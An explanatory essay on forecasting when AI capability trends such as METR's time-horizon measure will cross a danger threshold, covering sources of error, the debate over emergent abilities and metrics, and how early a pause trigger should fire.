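# Forecasting when AI capability trends will cross a danger threshold: the uncertainty, and how early a pause trigger should fire

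## How a fitted trend gives a crossing date, and where the date can go wrong

Developers of advanced AI models and outside evaluators test each new model on fixed sets of tasks and record its scores. The scores form a trend over several years, which analysts extend to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability. This estimate matters for safety policy. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) notes that many developers have committed to using measures of specific capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. A danger threshold is a capability level at which a developer or evaluator expects unacceptable risk without new safeguards. The crossing time is the date on which the capability actually reaches that level.

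A developer has to act before that date, on the basis of a forecast, because building and testing safeguards can take months, as can winding down a training programme. If it waits for a test result above the threshold, it has no time left to prepare. The time it needs between deciding to act and the measures taking effect is the lead time. Some developers may prefer to bind themselves with a pause trigger, a rule fixed in advance that stops or slows development once a stated condition holds. How early the trigger should fire depends on how far wrong the forecast date may be. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, advises decision-makers to set explicit triggers for reassessment and not to optimise around point estimates. To follow that advice, a developer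 has to know what kinds of error affect the estimate and how large each can be.

### The time horizon

The best-known trend in the field tracks the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled human. Kwa and colleagues developed this measure at METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that evaluates AI models.

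The researchers began with a fixed suite of 170 tasks, drawn mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out which of four files is a shell script, takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours. For most tasks, the researchers timed skilled professionals and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the task's length, but for some they had to estimate it. They then had each AI model attempt each task about eight times and scored every attempt as a success or a failure.

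Models succeed less often on longer tasks. To turn that pattern into one number per model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time the task takes a human. The fit gives two numbers for each model, h and β. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one minute to two changes the exponent as much as going from one hour to two.

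For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in early 2025, the fitted 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. The curve is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, so the same fit implies a success rate of roughly 20% on tasks of just under four hours. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore fails many tasks shorter than an hour and completes some longer ones. In a later note on the measure's limits, METR adds that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace half the time. It is not how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do.

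### From many horizons to one date

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against the date its developer announced the model, and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the trend's doubling time, which was 212 days for models from 2019 to early 2025. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the horizons are estimated without using the release dates, so the exponential pattern is an empirical finding rather than a product of the method.

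With a doubling time in hand, the crossing date follows from a short formula:

months to crossing = doubling time × log₂(danger level / present level)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings that remain. In an invented example, the best present model has a horizon of 10 hours, the danger threshold is 160 hours, and the doubling time is four months. The threshold is 16 times the present horizon, or four doublings away, so the trend reaches it in 16 months. The table varies one assumption at a time and repeats the calculation for a second invented threshold of 2,560 hours, which is eight doublings away.

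| Assumption | Months to 160 hours | Months to 2,560 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Present level 10 hours, doubling every 4 months | 16 | 32 |
| Doubling every 3 months | 12 | 24 |
| Doubling every 6 months | 24 | 48 |
| Present level really 20 hours | 12 | 28 |
| Present level really 5 hours | 20 | 36 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 13.8 | 22.8 |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 18.6 | 45.7 |

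If the estimate of the present level is wrong by a factor of two, the crossing date moves by one doubling time, four months here, however far away the threshold is. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more for distant thresholds, because it affects every remaining doubling. If the doubling time is six months instead of four, the trend crosses 160 hours eight months later and 2,560 hours sixteen months later.

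Kwa and colleagues found the same contrast in their forecast of when AI would handle month-long tasks. Starting from 39 minutes, the horizon had to double about eight times, which would take 4.8 years at 218 days per doubling. Using a doubling time twice as long added another 4.8 years, whereas halving the starting horizon added only 0.6 years.

The crossing date is late for a developer's own purposes because the trend line is fitted to announcement dates. A developer has a model before announcing it, so any danger would begin earlier, inside the company.

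### Five sources of error

The crossing date can be wrong if the forecaster misjudges the present level, the growth rate, the shape of the growth curve, or the location of the threshold. It can also be wrong if the chosen score does not measure the dangerous ability.

An error in level shifts the crossing date by a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. METR puts its usual error bars at about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models, because few tasks in the suite are hard enough to show where those models fail. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. At a doubling time of four months, the crossing would come about eight months sooner if the true value were at the top of that range, and five to six months later if it were at the bottom. For the later Opus 4.6, the interval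 ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A forecaster should therefore take the present level from the fitted line, which draws on many models, rather than from the latest model's score.

The human task times behind the scores add to the uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A systematic timing error as large as the normal spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which shifts the crossing date by nearly five months if the doubling time is four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Kwa and colleagues explain that the slope is more certain than the level because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, which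 moves the line up without changing its slope. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged suite, the new horizons generally fell inside the old intervals.

Timing errors leave the growth rate unchanged only if they are the same for short and long tasks. METR notes that most of the longest tasks lack a timed human attempt, so consistently misjudging their length would distort the recent part of the trend, where the strongest models are. Stronger people may also have taken on the harder tasks, a related bias that ErnestScribbler names but could not test. The choice of models matters more than either bias. Fitting only the 2024 models in Kwa and colleagues' data gives a doubling time of 104 days, about half the long-run figure, which would roughly halve the predicted wait until the threshold is crossed.

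The crossing date also depends on the shape of the growth curve. A straight line on the logarithmic plot has described the past, but there are reasons to expect it to bend. Kwa and colleagues observe that a system that could do everything human experts can, at a given success rate and at any task length, would have an infinite time horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the trend must first become superexponential, meaning that its doubling time gets shorter. In the invented example, doublings that go on shrinking by 10% add up to only 40 months, after which the horizon has no upper limit. Kwa and colleagues also expect AI systems that take over parts of AI research to speed up progress, and limits on computing power to slow it somewhat. The size of any bend is hard to estimate from the data. According to METR, changing a single parameter for the bend in the timelines model of the AI Futures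 Project, a forecasting group, can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

Measuring capability in hours creates another problem with the trend's shape. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 METR tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore grow from 3 to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no prior reason to expect the roughly straight relation found elsewhere to hold for longer tasks. If difficulty is also flat somewhere between the current horizon and the threshold, the horizon could double several times with little gain in ability, and the crossing would come earlier than the trend predicts. A steep rise in difficulty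 there would delay the crossing.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, and after rescaling, those estimates nearly coincided with METR's horizons. So the rise in ability has held up against this criticism so far, but the conversion of ability into hours is less secure, and a threshold stated in hours depends on that conversion. The exact form of the success curve seems to matter less within the tested range. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) replaced the logistic curve with a simple exponential decay on a set of mathematics problems and got horizons of the same order of magnitude.

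The threshold may also be in the wrong place, which has the same effect on the formula as an error in level. With a doubling time of four months, the crossing comes four months sooner if danger begins at 80 hours rather than 160. More tests of the model will not correct this error, because they don't measure how much harm a given ability makes possible. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, about 167 hours, partly because that is roughly when a new employee starts to be useful, and they say intuition played a part. Sarma and colleagues suggest that AI systems completing "multiweek" software projects on their own would be one sign that forecasters should revise their longer timelines. "Multiweek" could mean two weeks (80 working hours) or six (240), and at the same doubling time those readings put the crossing more than six months apart.

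The threshold also depends on the required success rate. A 50% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying without consequences, but an operation that one mistake would expose needs a much higher rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about one-fifth as long as 50% horizons. If the danger requires 80% reliability on 160-hour tasks, the crossing date in the invented example comes about nine months later. Nobody can yet do this calculation for 99% reliability. METR estimates that it would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring errors.

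The last source of error, and the hardest to bound, is the gap between the score and the dangerous ability. The size of the resulting error in the crossing date depends on how the score and the ability are related.

If the dangerous ability lags behind the score by a constant factor, the date shifts by a fixed amount, though perhaps a large one. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to fields such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. For visual computer use, METR's later note puts horizons 40 to 100 times lower than for software. If the danger lay in visual computer use, and horizons there grew as fast as in software, a forecast from software scores would put the crossing 21 to 27 months too early in the invented example. Kwa and colleagues offer some evidence for a constant lag. They rated their tasks on 16 features of "messiness",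 such as unclear goals or scarce resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as quickly. However, none of those tasks scored above 8 out of 16, so the finding covers only the less messy half of the scale. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

If the dangerous ability grows at a different speed, the error widens every month. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the 80% horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. That comparison covers a few months at one company, though Naam also uses data from Google to argue that real work is messier than the benchmarks. This kind of comparison could reveal a wrong growth rate, although everyday research work is not the same as a dangerous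 capability.

Task length may also fail to predict whether a model succeeds. OpenAI found on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although price ought to track the hours involved. METR reports this result in a note and says it has no explanation. Witkin takes the most sceptical position, arguing in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are so contrived that the scores reveal almost nothing about large-scale effects. That goes too far for a developer worried about autonomous software work, which the tasks at least partly resemble. His objection is much stronger for biological weapons or persuasion, where a forecast would need scores from tests of those abilities.

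### What the error bars cover

Published trend lines usually come with a shaded band that doesn't show the full uncertainty about the date, though readers easily assume it does. In METR's 2025 chart, the band is a confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples if the statistical model is right. Kwa and colleagues calculated it using a hierarchical bootstrap. They re-estimated the result 10,000 times, each time resampling first the families of related tasks, then the tasks, then the single attempts, and recorded how much the result varied. The order matters because repeated attempts at a task tend to have similar outcomes. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of model-task pairs, the model either always succeeded or always failed, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much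 less information than attempts at eight separate tasks.

The 95% confidence interval for the 212-day doubling time ran from 171 to 249 days. An interval of the same relative width around the hypothetical four-month doubling time would put the crossing between about 13 and 19 months away.

Any harm would come from a particular model that passes the threshold, so the date needs a prediction interval, which is a range for a future observation. It adds the scatter of single models to the uncertainty of the fitted trend, so it is wider than the interval for the trend alone. If a typical model lies a factor of 1.5 above or below the line, that scatter alone shifts the crossing date by more than two months in the example. When several developers release models, the first to pass the threshold will probably be one that lies above the line, and it will pass before the line does.

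Some of this scatter would remain even if forecasters knew the trend perfectly. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) analyses a mathematical model of explosive AI progress in which new ideas arrive at random, and separates this randomness from uncertainty about the model's parameters. In one worked case, with every parameter known, the 90% predictive band for the remaining time ran from about half the expected wait to 1.7 times it. As the event approached, the band narrowed in proportion to the expected wait. These proportions apply to that class of models and may not hold for real AI development.

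Neither kind of interval accounts for the chance that the fitted curve has the wrong shape. If someone resamples the data 10,000 times and fits a straight line each time, the band shows only how much those lines differ. It doesn't account for a trend that bends after the last data point. Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis contains a small example. When they let the relation between human time and difficulty bend, the estimates for some models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. Kwa and colleagues warn that their analysis of the forecast date leaves out future changes in the trend and the gap between test tasks and real ones, and that most of their uncertainty comes from these.

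*Let Time Tell* (2026), a paper on estimating trends in interrupted data, calculates for several families of curves how far apart two curves can be beyond the observed period if they agree everywhere within it. Two straight lines that agree on the data agree everywhere, so the uncertainty is zero. If the curves may bend but their slope can never exceed a fixed limit, the possible gap grows in proportion to the distance beyond the data. If they need only keep rising, the gap has no limit. The width of the forecast therefore depends on which curves the forecaster allowed before looking at the data.

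A developer that doesn't know the shape of the curve has to use judgement to set limits on the growth rate if it wants a wide enough range of crossing dates. In the invented example, suppose its experts are confident that the horizon will always take between two and eight months to double. The remaining four doublings would then take 8 to 32 months. A developer with a lead time of nine months would already be late if growth followed the fastest curve.

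## Emergent abilities: whether sudden jumps come from the models or from the metric

A trend can give a crossing date only if earlier models' scores help predict later ones. For some abilities, they may barely help. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On tasks that test such an ability, scores stay close to random guessing as models grow, then rise well above it once the models pass a certain size. Extending the flat part of the curve would predict no progress. If a dangerous ability emerged this way, its developer would get no warning from the scores until a model already had it.

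Wei and colleagues plotted other researchers' published results against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In eight of their examples, the model sees a few solved problems before solving a new one. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then jumped. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than chance, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

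A flat curve can mislead experts. In one of the examples, the Word in Context test, a model has to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model failed it, and its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be to blame. Google later trained PaLM, which has the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it scored above chance.

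An ability does not always appear at the same model size. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat chance, but LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. They suggest that better training data and differences in design may explain the difference. A danger threshold stated as an amount of compute could therefore miss a smaller model that has the dangerous ability.

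### How steady progress can look like a jump

Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring rules explained part of the pattern. A rule that awards a point only when every part of a long answer is right gives no credit for partial progress. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo turned this suspicion into a mathematical model and tested it in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023).

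Their model starts from the error a language model makes in predicting the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. As models grow, this error tends to fall smoothly, so the probability p of getting a single token right rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and errors are independent, then:

probability that the whole answer is right ≈ p^L

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L(1 − p)

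The first quantity stays near zero for most values of p and then climbs steeply, while the second changes in proportion to p. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but they find the approximation reproduces the shape of the published jumps.

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which several steps must all succeed. The table shows the results for ten steps, and the last column gives the chance of no successes in a test of 100 such problems.

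| Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Whole-task success | Chance of a zero score on 100 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% | 91% |
| 0.60 | 6 | 0.6% | 55% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 8 | 11% | near 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 35% | near 0 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% | near 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% | near 0 |

When a model's per-step accuracy on a ten-step task rises from 0.50 to 0.70, it gets two more steps right on average, but its whole-task score rises by less than three percentage points. The same two-step gain raises the score by 32 points when accuracy goes from 0.70 to 0.90. A small test makes this contrast look even sharper because it usually misses rare successes. With 100 problems, the lowest score above zero is 1%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero and appear to have no ability.

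The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites three-digit addition as a striking case of an emergent ability. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the cube roots of those scores give the accuracy per digit, which is about 22%, 43% and 93%. The step from 6 to 13 billion is roughly one doubling in size, and the step from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four. On this rough calculation, accuracy per digit rose by about 19 points per doubling at first and about 13 afterwards, so it did not accelerate when the share of correct sums appeared to jump.

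### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which had to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only a fully correct answer earned a point, performance jumped with model size for answers of four or five digits. The researchers then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct them, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest models scored above chance under the all-or-nothing rule, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

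The researchers next looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. By a numerical criterion for sudden gains, at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed any. In a separate, hand-marked list of claimed cases, two metrics accounted for more than 92%. One was exact string match, which requires the output to equal the target. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives a point only if the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. The 92% share would be stronger evidence with a count of how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, because widely used metrics would account for many cases even if they didn't cause the jumps. The researchers also took tasks on which LaMDA showed a jump under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with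 the Brier score, which measures the squared error in the model's probabilities, and the jumps disappeared.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In one experiment, they used small networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted an image as reconstructed only if its error fell below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the jumps in language models. The researchers claim that some reported emergent abilities are illusory and leave open whether others are real.

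### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

The strongest early counter-evidence came from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models during training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and they ran twelve tests on the checkpoints. They then compared the scores with the pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text and falls as the model learns.

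On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. On MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Models of all three sizes began to improve at about the same loss. Du and colleagues therefore redefined emergence by loss instead of size. They call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

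Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of MMLU and C-Eval with continuous metrics. The probability that the models gave to the right answer stayed flat and then rose at about the same loss as before. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues deny that this reflects any understanding of the questions. On a four-option exam, a model that always gives option A 100% has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model looks far superior, although neither has learned which answers are right. Only a score below 0.75 shows real progress. By that standard, they argue, only the largest LaMDA model had any ability on the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues rescored. This last argument depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled their scores.

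Du and colleagues raise a similar objection to measuring only the probability a model assigns to the correct option. Another team had used this measure and found smooth progress on almost all of BIG-Bench. But a model that learns what exam answers generally sound like will assign higher probability to the wrong options too. In that team's own data, the probabilities of right and wrong options rose together and separated only at the end of training. A smooth curve on this measure can therefore reflect growing general fluency while the model still can't choose the correct option.

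However, Du and colleagues found that scores stayed flat until the tipping point and then climbed gradually, rather than jumping, as the loss kept falling. The flat stretch gives a forecaster no warning, but the climb may give some if the developer tests often enough to catch its beginning. They also studied a limited range of model sizes and do not claim that larger models will show new tipping points.

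Berti and colleagues more directly dispute the claim that the jumps vanish. They argue that token edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has one digit wrong but has missed by 7,000. They also object that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted some results on a logarithmic axis, where a rise from 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. Their example against the numerical criterion for a jump is four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call this a jump, but it gets a value of 8.5, far below the 100 that the criterion required. That value is also below the range of 20 to 100 that Berti and colleagues propose to count as emergent, so their proposal would not fix the problem. The 92% figure does not depend on the criterion, because it comes from the cases marked by hand.

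Some of their counterexamples are weaker. They cite a sudden gain in French-to-English translation as evidence that jumps also appear under continuous metrics. The gain was measured with BLEU, which compares short runs of words with a reference translation. Schaeffer and colleagues had already shown in simulations that BLEU drops sharply when the error per token increases slightly, so the translation result is not evidence against their argument.

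### Later evidence on loss and random seeds

The models in this dispute are old, and their successors have mastered many of the tests. Berti and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 96.4% of the English word problems on which Du and colleagues had found a tipping point. More recently, researchers have moved from asking whether a particular curve has a jump to asking what produces one.

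According to the survey, Gu and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on a mixture of web text and invented biographies began to learn the biographical facts abruptly, both as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The change also appeared in the loss on unseen text, which is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it. Because the data were artificial, the result does not show how often such changes occur in ordinary training.

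Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose work Berti and colleagues also describe, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. Every training run depends on a random seed, a number that sets things like the model's starting values. The researchers trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on simple tasks, varying only the seed. Near the size at which an ability appears, the runs fell into two groups, one that had clearly learned the task and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose smoothly, though a single run could still go abruptly from failure to success. In a second experiment, the researchers reset parts of two language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and continued training with 80 seeds. The scores again formed separate groups, even under a continuous metric.

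Suppose a training run has a 30% chance of producing an ability at one model size and a 60% chance at the next. A developer that trains one model of each size will see failure followed by success 42% of the time, which looks like a jump. It will see two failures 28% of the time, two successes 18% of the time, and an apparent loss of the ability 12% of the time. Even a forecaster who knew the probabilities exactly couldn't predict which of these would happen. Frontier developers can't train hundreds of copies of their largest model to measure the probabilities, and it is uncertain how far results from small models carry over to large ones.

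In another 2025 study covered by the survey, Sun and Wang analysed two collections of 1,186 and 4,569 models and found no sharp transitions on any of twelve benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because the average over thousands of models would rise gradually even if each kind of model acquired an ability suddenly but at a different size. A developer has to worry about whether the particular model it is training will jump, which the average can't rule out.

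Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that performance curves cannot settle the question. On this view, emergence is behaviour of a whole network that nobody can derive from its individual neurons, and disputes over metrics and loss miss this. For setting a threshold, whether anyone can predict the behaviour in time matters more than how emergence is defined.

### Attempts to predict a jump

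The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early success. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate on each problem instead of the plain success rate. The logarithm separates a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts from one that succeeds once in a hundred. The prediction was close for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

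The method works only if small models succeed at least occasionally. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the logarithm of a success rate is undefined when small models never succeed. Repeating each problem many times extends the method to rarer successes but takes more computation. The method cannot predict an ability that small models lack altogether, which is the kind a developer would most like to foresee.

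Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task, may give an earlier signal. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reported that fine-tuned models begin to beat chance at a smaller scale than models that only see a few examples in their prompt. The more examples the researchers used for fine-tuning, the smaller that scale was. By measuring this shift in small models, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If a developer's largest training run grew fourfold each year, a successful prediction would give about one year's notice. For a dangerous task, the developer would have to collect examples and deliberately train a model to perform it.

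Du and colleagues found that models with the same loss performed alike whatever their size, so checkpoints from a small model trained for a long time can reveal a tipping point before a larger model reaches it. Size alone would have misled an observer, because models of up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on the four difficult tests when trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens passed the tipping point. But a tipping point becomes known only after some model has passed it. The loss value of 2.2 also applies only to that mix of training text and that tokenizer, so another developer could not adopt it as a trigger. Berti and colleagues cite later work by Elhady and colleagues in which two models trained on different data predicted text equally well but differed greatly in ability.

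Scores on multiple-choice exams are especially hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined five families of models on twelve such benchmarks. They found that each step in computing a score, from the probability of the correct answer to the final mark, weakened the score's relationship with compute. The main cause is that the mark also depends on the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and each of the others 10%. It answers correctly. A larger model might give the right option 30% but one wrong option 35%, and so answer incorrectly even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well. This agrees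 with Du and colleagues' objection to scoring the correct option alone.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), a review of published results, suggests that successful predictions are the exception. Performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend with scale in only 39% of the cases reviewed, and small changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that the same approach would work for a different ability.

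All of these methods also cover mainly pre-training. Newer systems gain much of their reasoning ability from later reinforcement learning and from extra computation while answering, as Berti and colleagues describe. A forecast from pre-training loss leaves out whatever these add.

### From a smooth score to a danger threshold

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. Even if those forecasts were perfect, a developer would still have to convert the smooth score into the chance that a model completes a harmful task. Many attacks are useful only if every essential step works, so an attacker who gets nine steps out of ten right may gain nothing. An all-or-nothing score can therefore describe the harm accurately even though it distorts the trend.

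The conversion can move the crossing date by years. In an invented example, a model performs each step of a task with 95% accuracy, and its error rate halves every year. The table shows how long it would take the model to reach two levels of reliability on tasks of different lengths, assuming errors are independent.

| Steps that must all succeed | Years until 50% success | Years until 90% success |
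|---|---|---|
| 10 | already reached | 2.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 5.6 |

This example assumes that the model's progress is known exactly, so the dates differ only because the length of the harmful task and the required reliability differ. Each doubling in the number of steps delays the date by about one year, because the error rate takes that long to halve. A developer that does not know whether an attack has 20 essential steps or 100 cannot reduce this uncertainty by testing single steps more precisely.

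Assuming that errors are independent will often make the forecast date too late. If a model's mistakes cluster in certain tasks, it completes more of the others from start to finish. In the extreme case, a model with 95% accuracy per step would get every step right in 95% of ten-step tasks and every step wrong in the rest. Its whole-task success rate would be 95%, instead of the 60% predicted by assuming independence. A model that corrects its own mistakes would also do better than the formula predicts.

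Repeated attempts can make an ability dangerous while its score is still close to zero. At 60% accuracy per step, a model completes a ten-step task only 0.6% of the time, so a test with 100 such problems will probably record no successes. An attacker who could make 100 independent attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure may be lower, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way, as Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data. When attackers can easily repeat their attempts to cause a harm, a developer needs tests large enough to detect rare successes.

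Critics of capability charts also make a broader objection that applies even to smooth metrics. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but equal gains in score may not be equal gains in ability. If they aren't, the scores only rank the models, and a claim such as "progress has doubled in speed" depends on the scale chosen.

The ten-step task shows why this affects the date. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have accuracies per step of 80%, 90% and 95%. Their whole-task success rates are 11%, 35% and 60%, which lie almost on a straight line. If that line continues, whole-task success will reach 90% about 15 months after the last model. But the error rate per step has halved each year, and if that pattern continues, reaching 90% will take about 27 months. Both trends fit the three results, so there is no reason to prefer one date to the other based on these results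 alone.

Combining many benchmarks does not remove the problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, assumes that scores on each benchmark follow an S-shaped curve of the same basic form as ability rises, differing only in difficulty and steepness. The distances between models on the index depend on this assumption. If the true curves have different forms, the index may still rank the models correctly but misstate the distances between them. The time horizon has a similar weakness, since difficulty for AI models does not rise evenly with the time a task takes people.

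There are two replies to this objection. First, a ranking is enough to judge whether a model has already crossed a danger threshold, provided the developer has a task or an earlier model that marks the threshold. Second, a scale can earn some trust if trends fitted to it have correctly predicted later models, even if its units don't measure ability evenly. But that trust extends only as far as the predictions have been checked, and a danger threshold usually lies beyond that range. If the two scales in the example are the only plausible ones, a developer that plans for the 15-month or the 27-month date risks preparing a year too early or a year too late, respectively.

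## METR's forecast of month-long tasks: how the choice of models and curve moves the date

Two curves can fit the same scores equally well and still reach a threshold a year apart. The best-known forecast in the field has this weakness. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated when AI models would first have a 50% time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They could not rule out that a system able to complete month-long tasks even half the time might cause catastrophic harm, so their date is also a rough forecast for a danger threshold.

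### The 2025 forecast and its interval

The researchers drew their 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 tasks, mostly software work that takes people between one minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench supplied seven machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. The researchers wrote the other 66 themselves and kept them to between 1 and 30 seconds because the oldest models fail at almost anything longer. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. A month of work is more than five times as long as the longest task, so the forecast extends the trend beyond what this suite can test.

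The first version of the paper fitted the trend to 11 leading models and found a doubling time of 212 days. Extending that trend gave a central date in late 2029 for the one-month horizon, with an 80% confidence interval from late 2028 to early 2031. To find out where the uncertainty came from, the researchers varied one element of the analysis at a time, making 10,000 random changes to each and recording the resulting dates.

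| Element | Random change |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Draw a new set of tasks from the suite, with repeats |
| Attempts | Draw a new set of attempts at each task |
| Models | Draw a new set of models for the trend line |
| Fitting choices | Change how much large task families count and how strongly the fit avoids steep curves |
| Human times | Multiply each task's length by a random factor, as large as the usual variation between people |

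Most of the spread in the forecast date came from which tasks and attempts were sampled. The suite is small, and tasks that take people the same amount of time vary widely in difficulty for AI models, so a different sample of tasks could have noticeably changed the date. The combined interval was still only about two years wide, because the analysis gave little probability to a doubling time much longer than eight months.

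The shaded band in METR's chart leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a preprint on the economics of AI coding tools, projects when AI will reach 167-hour tasks by resampling only the models, so its band leaves out the uncertainty from the tasks. Both bands come from 10,000 repetitions and surround the same kind of line, but neither can be used to check the other because they cover different sources of uncertainty.

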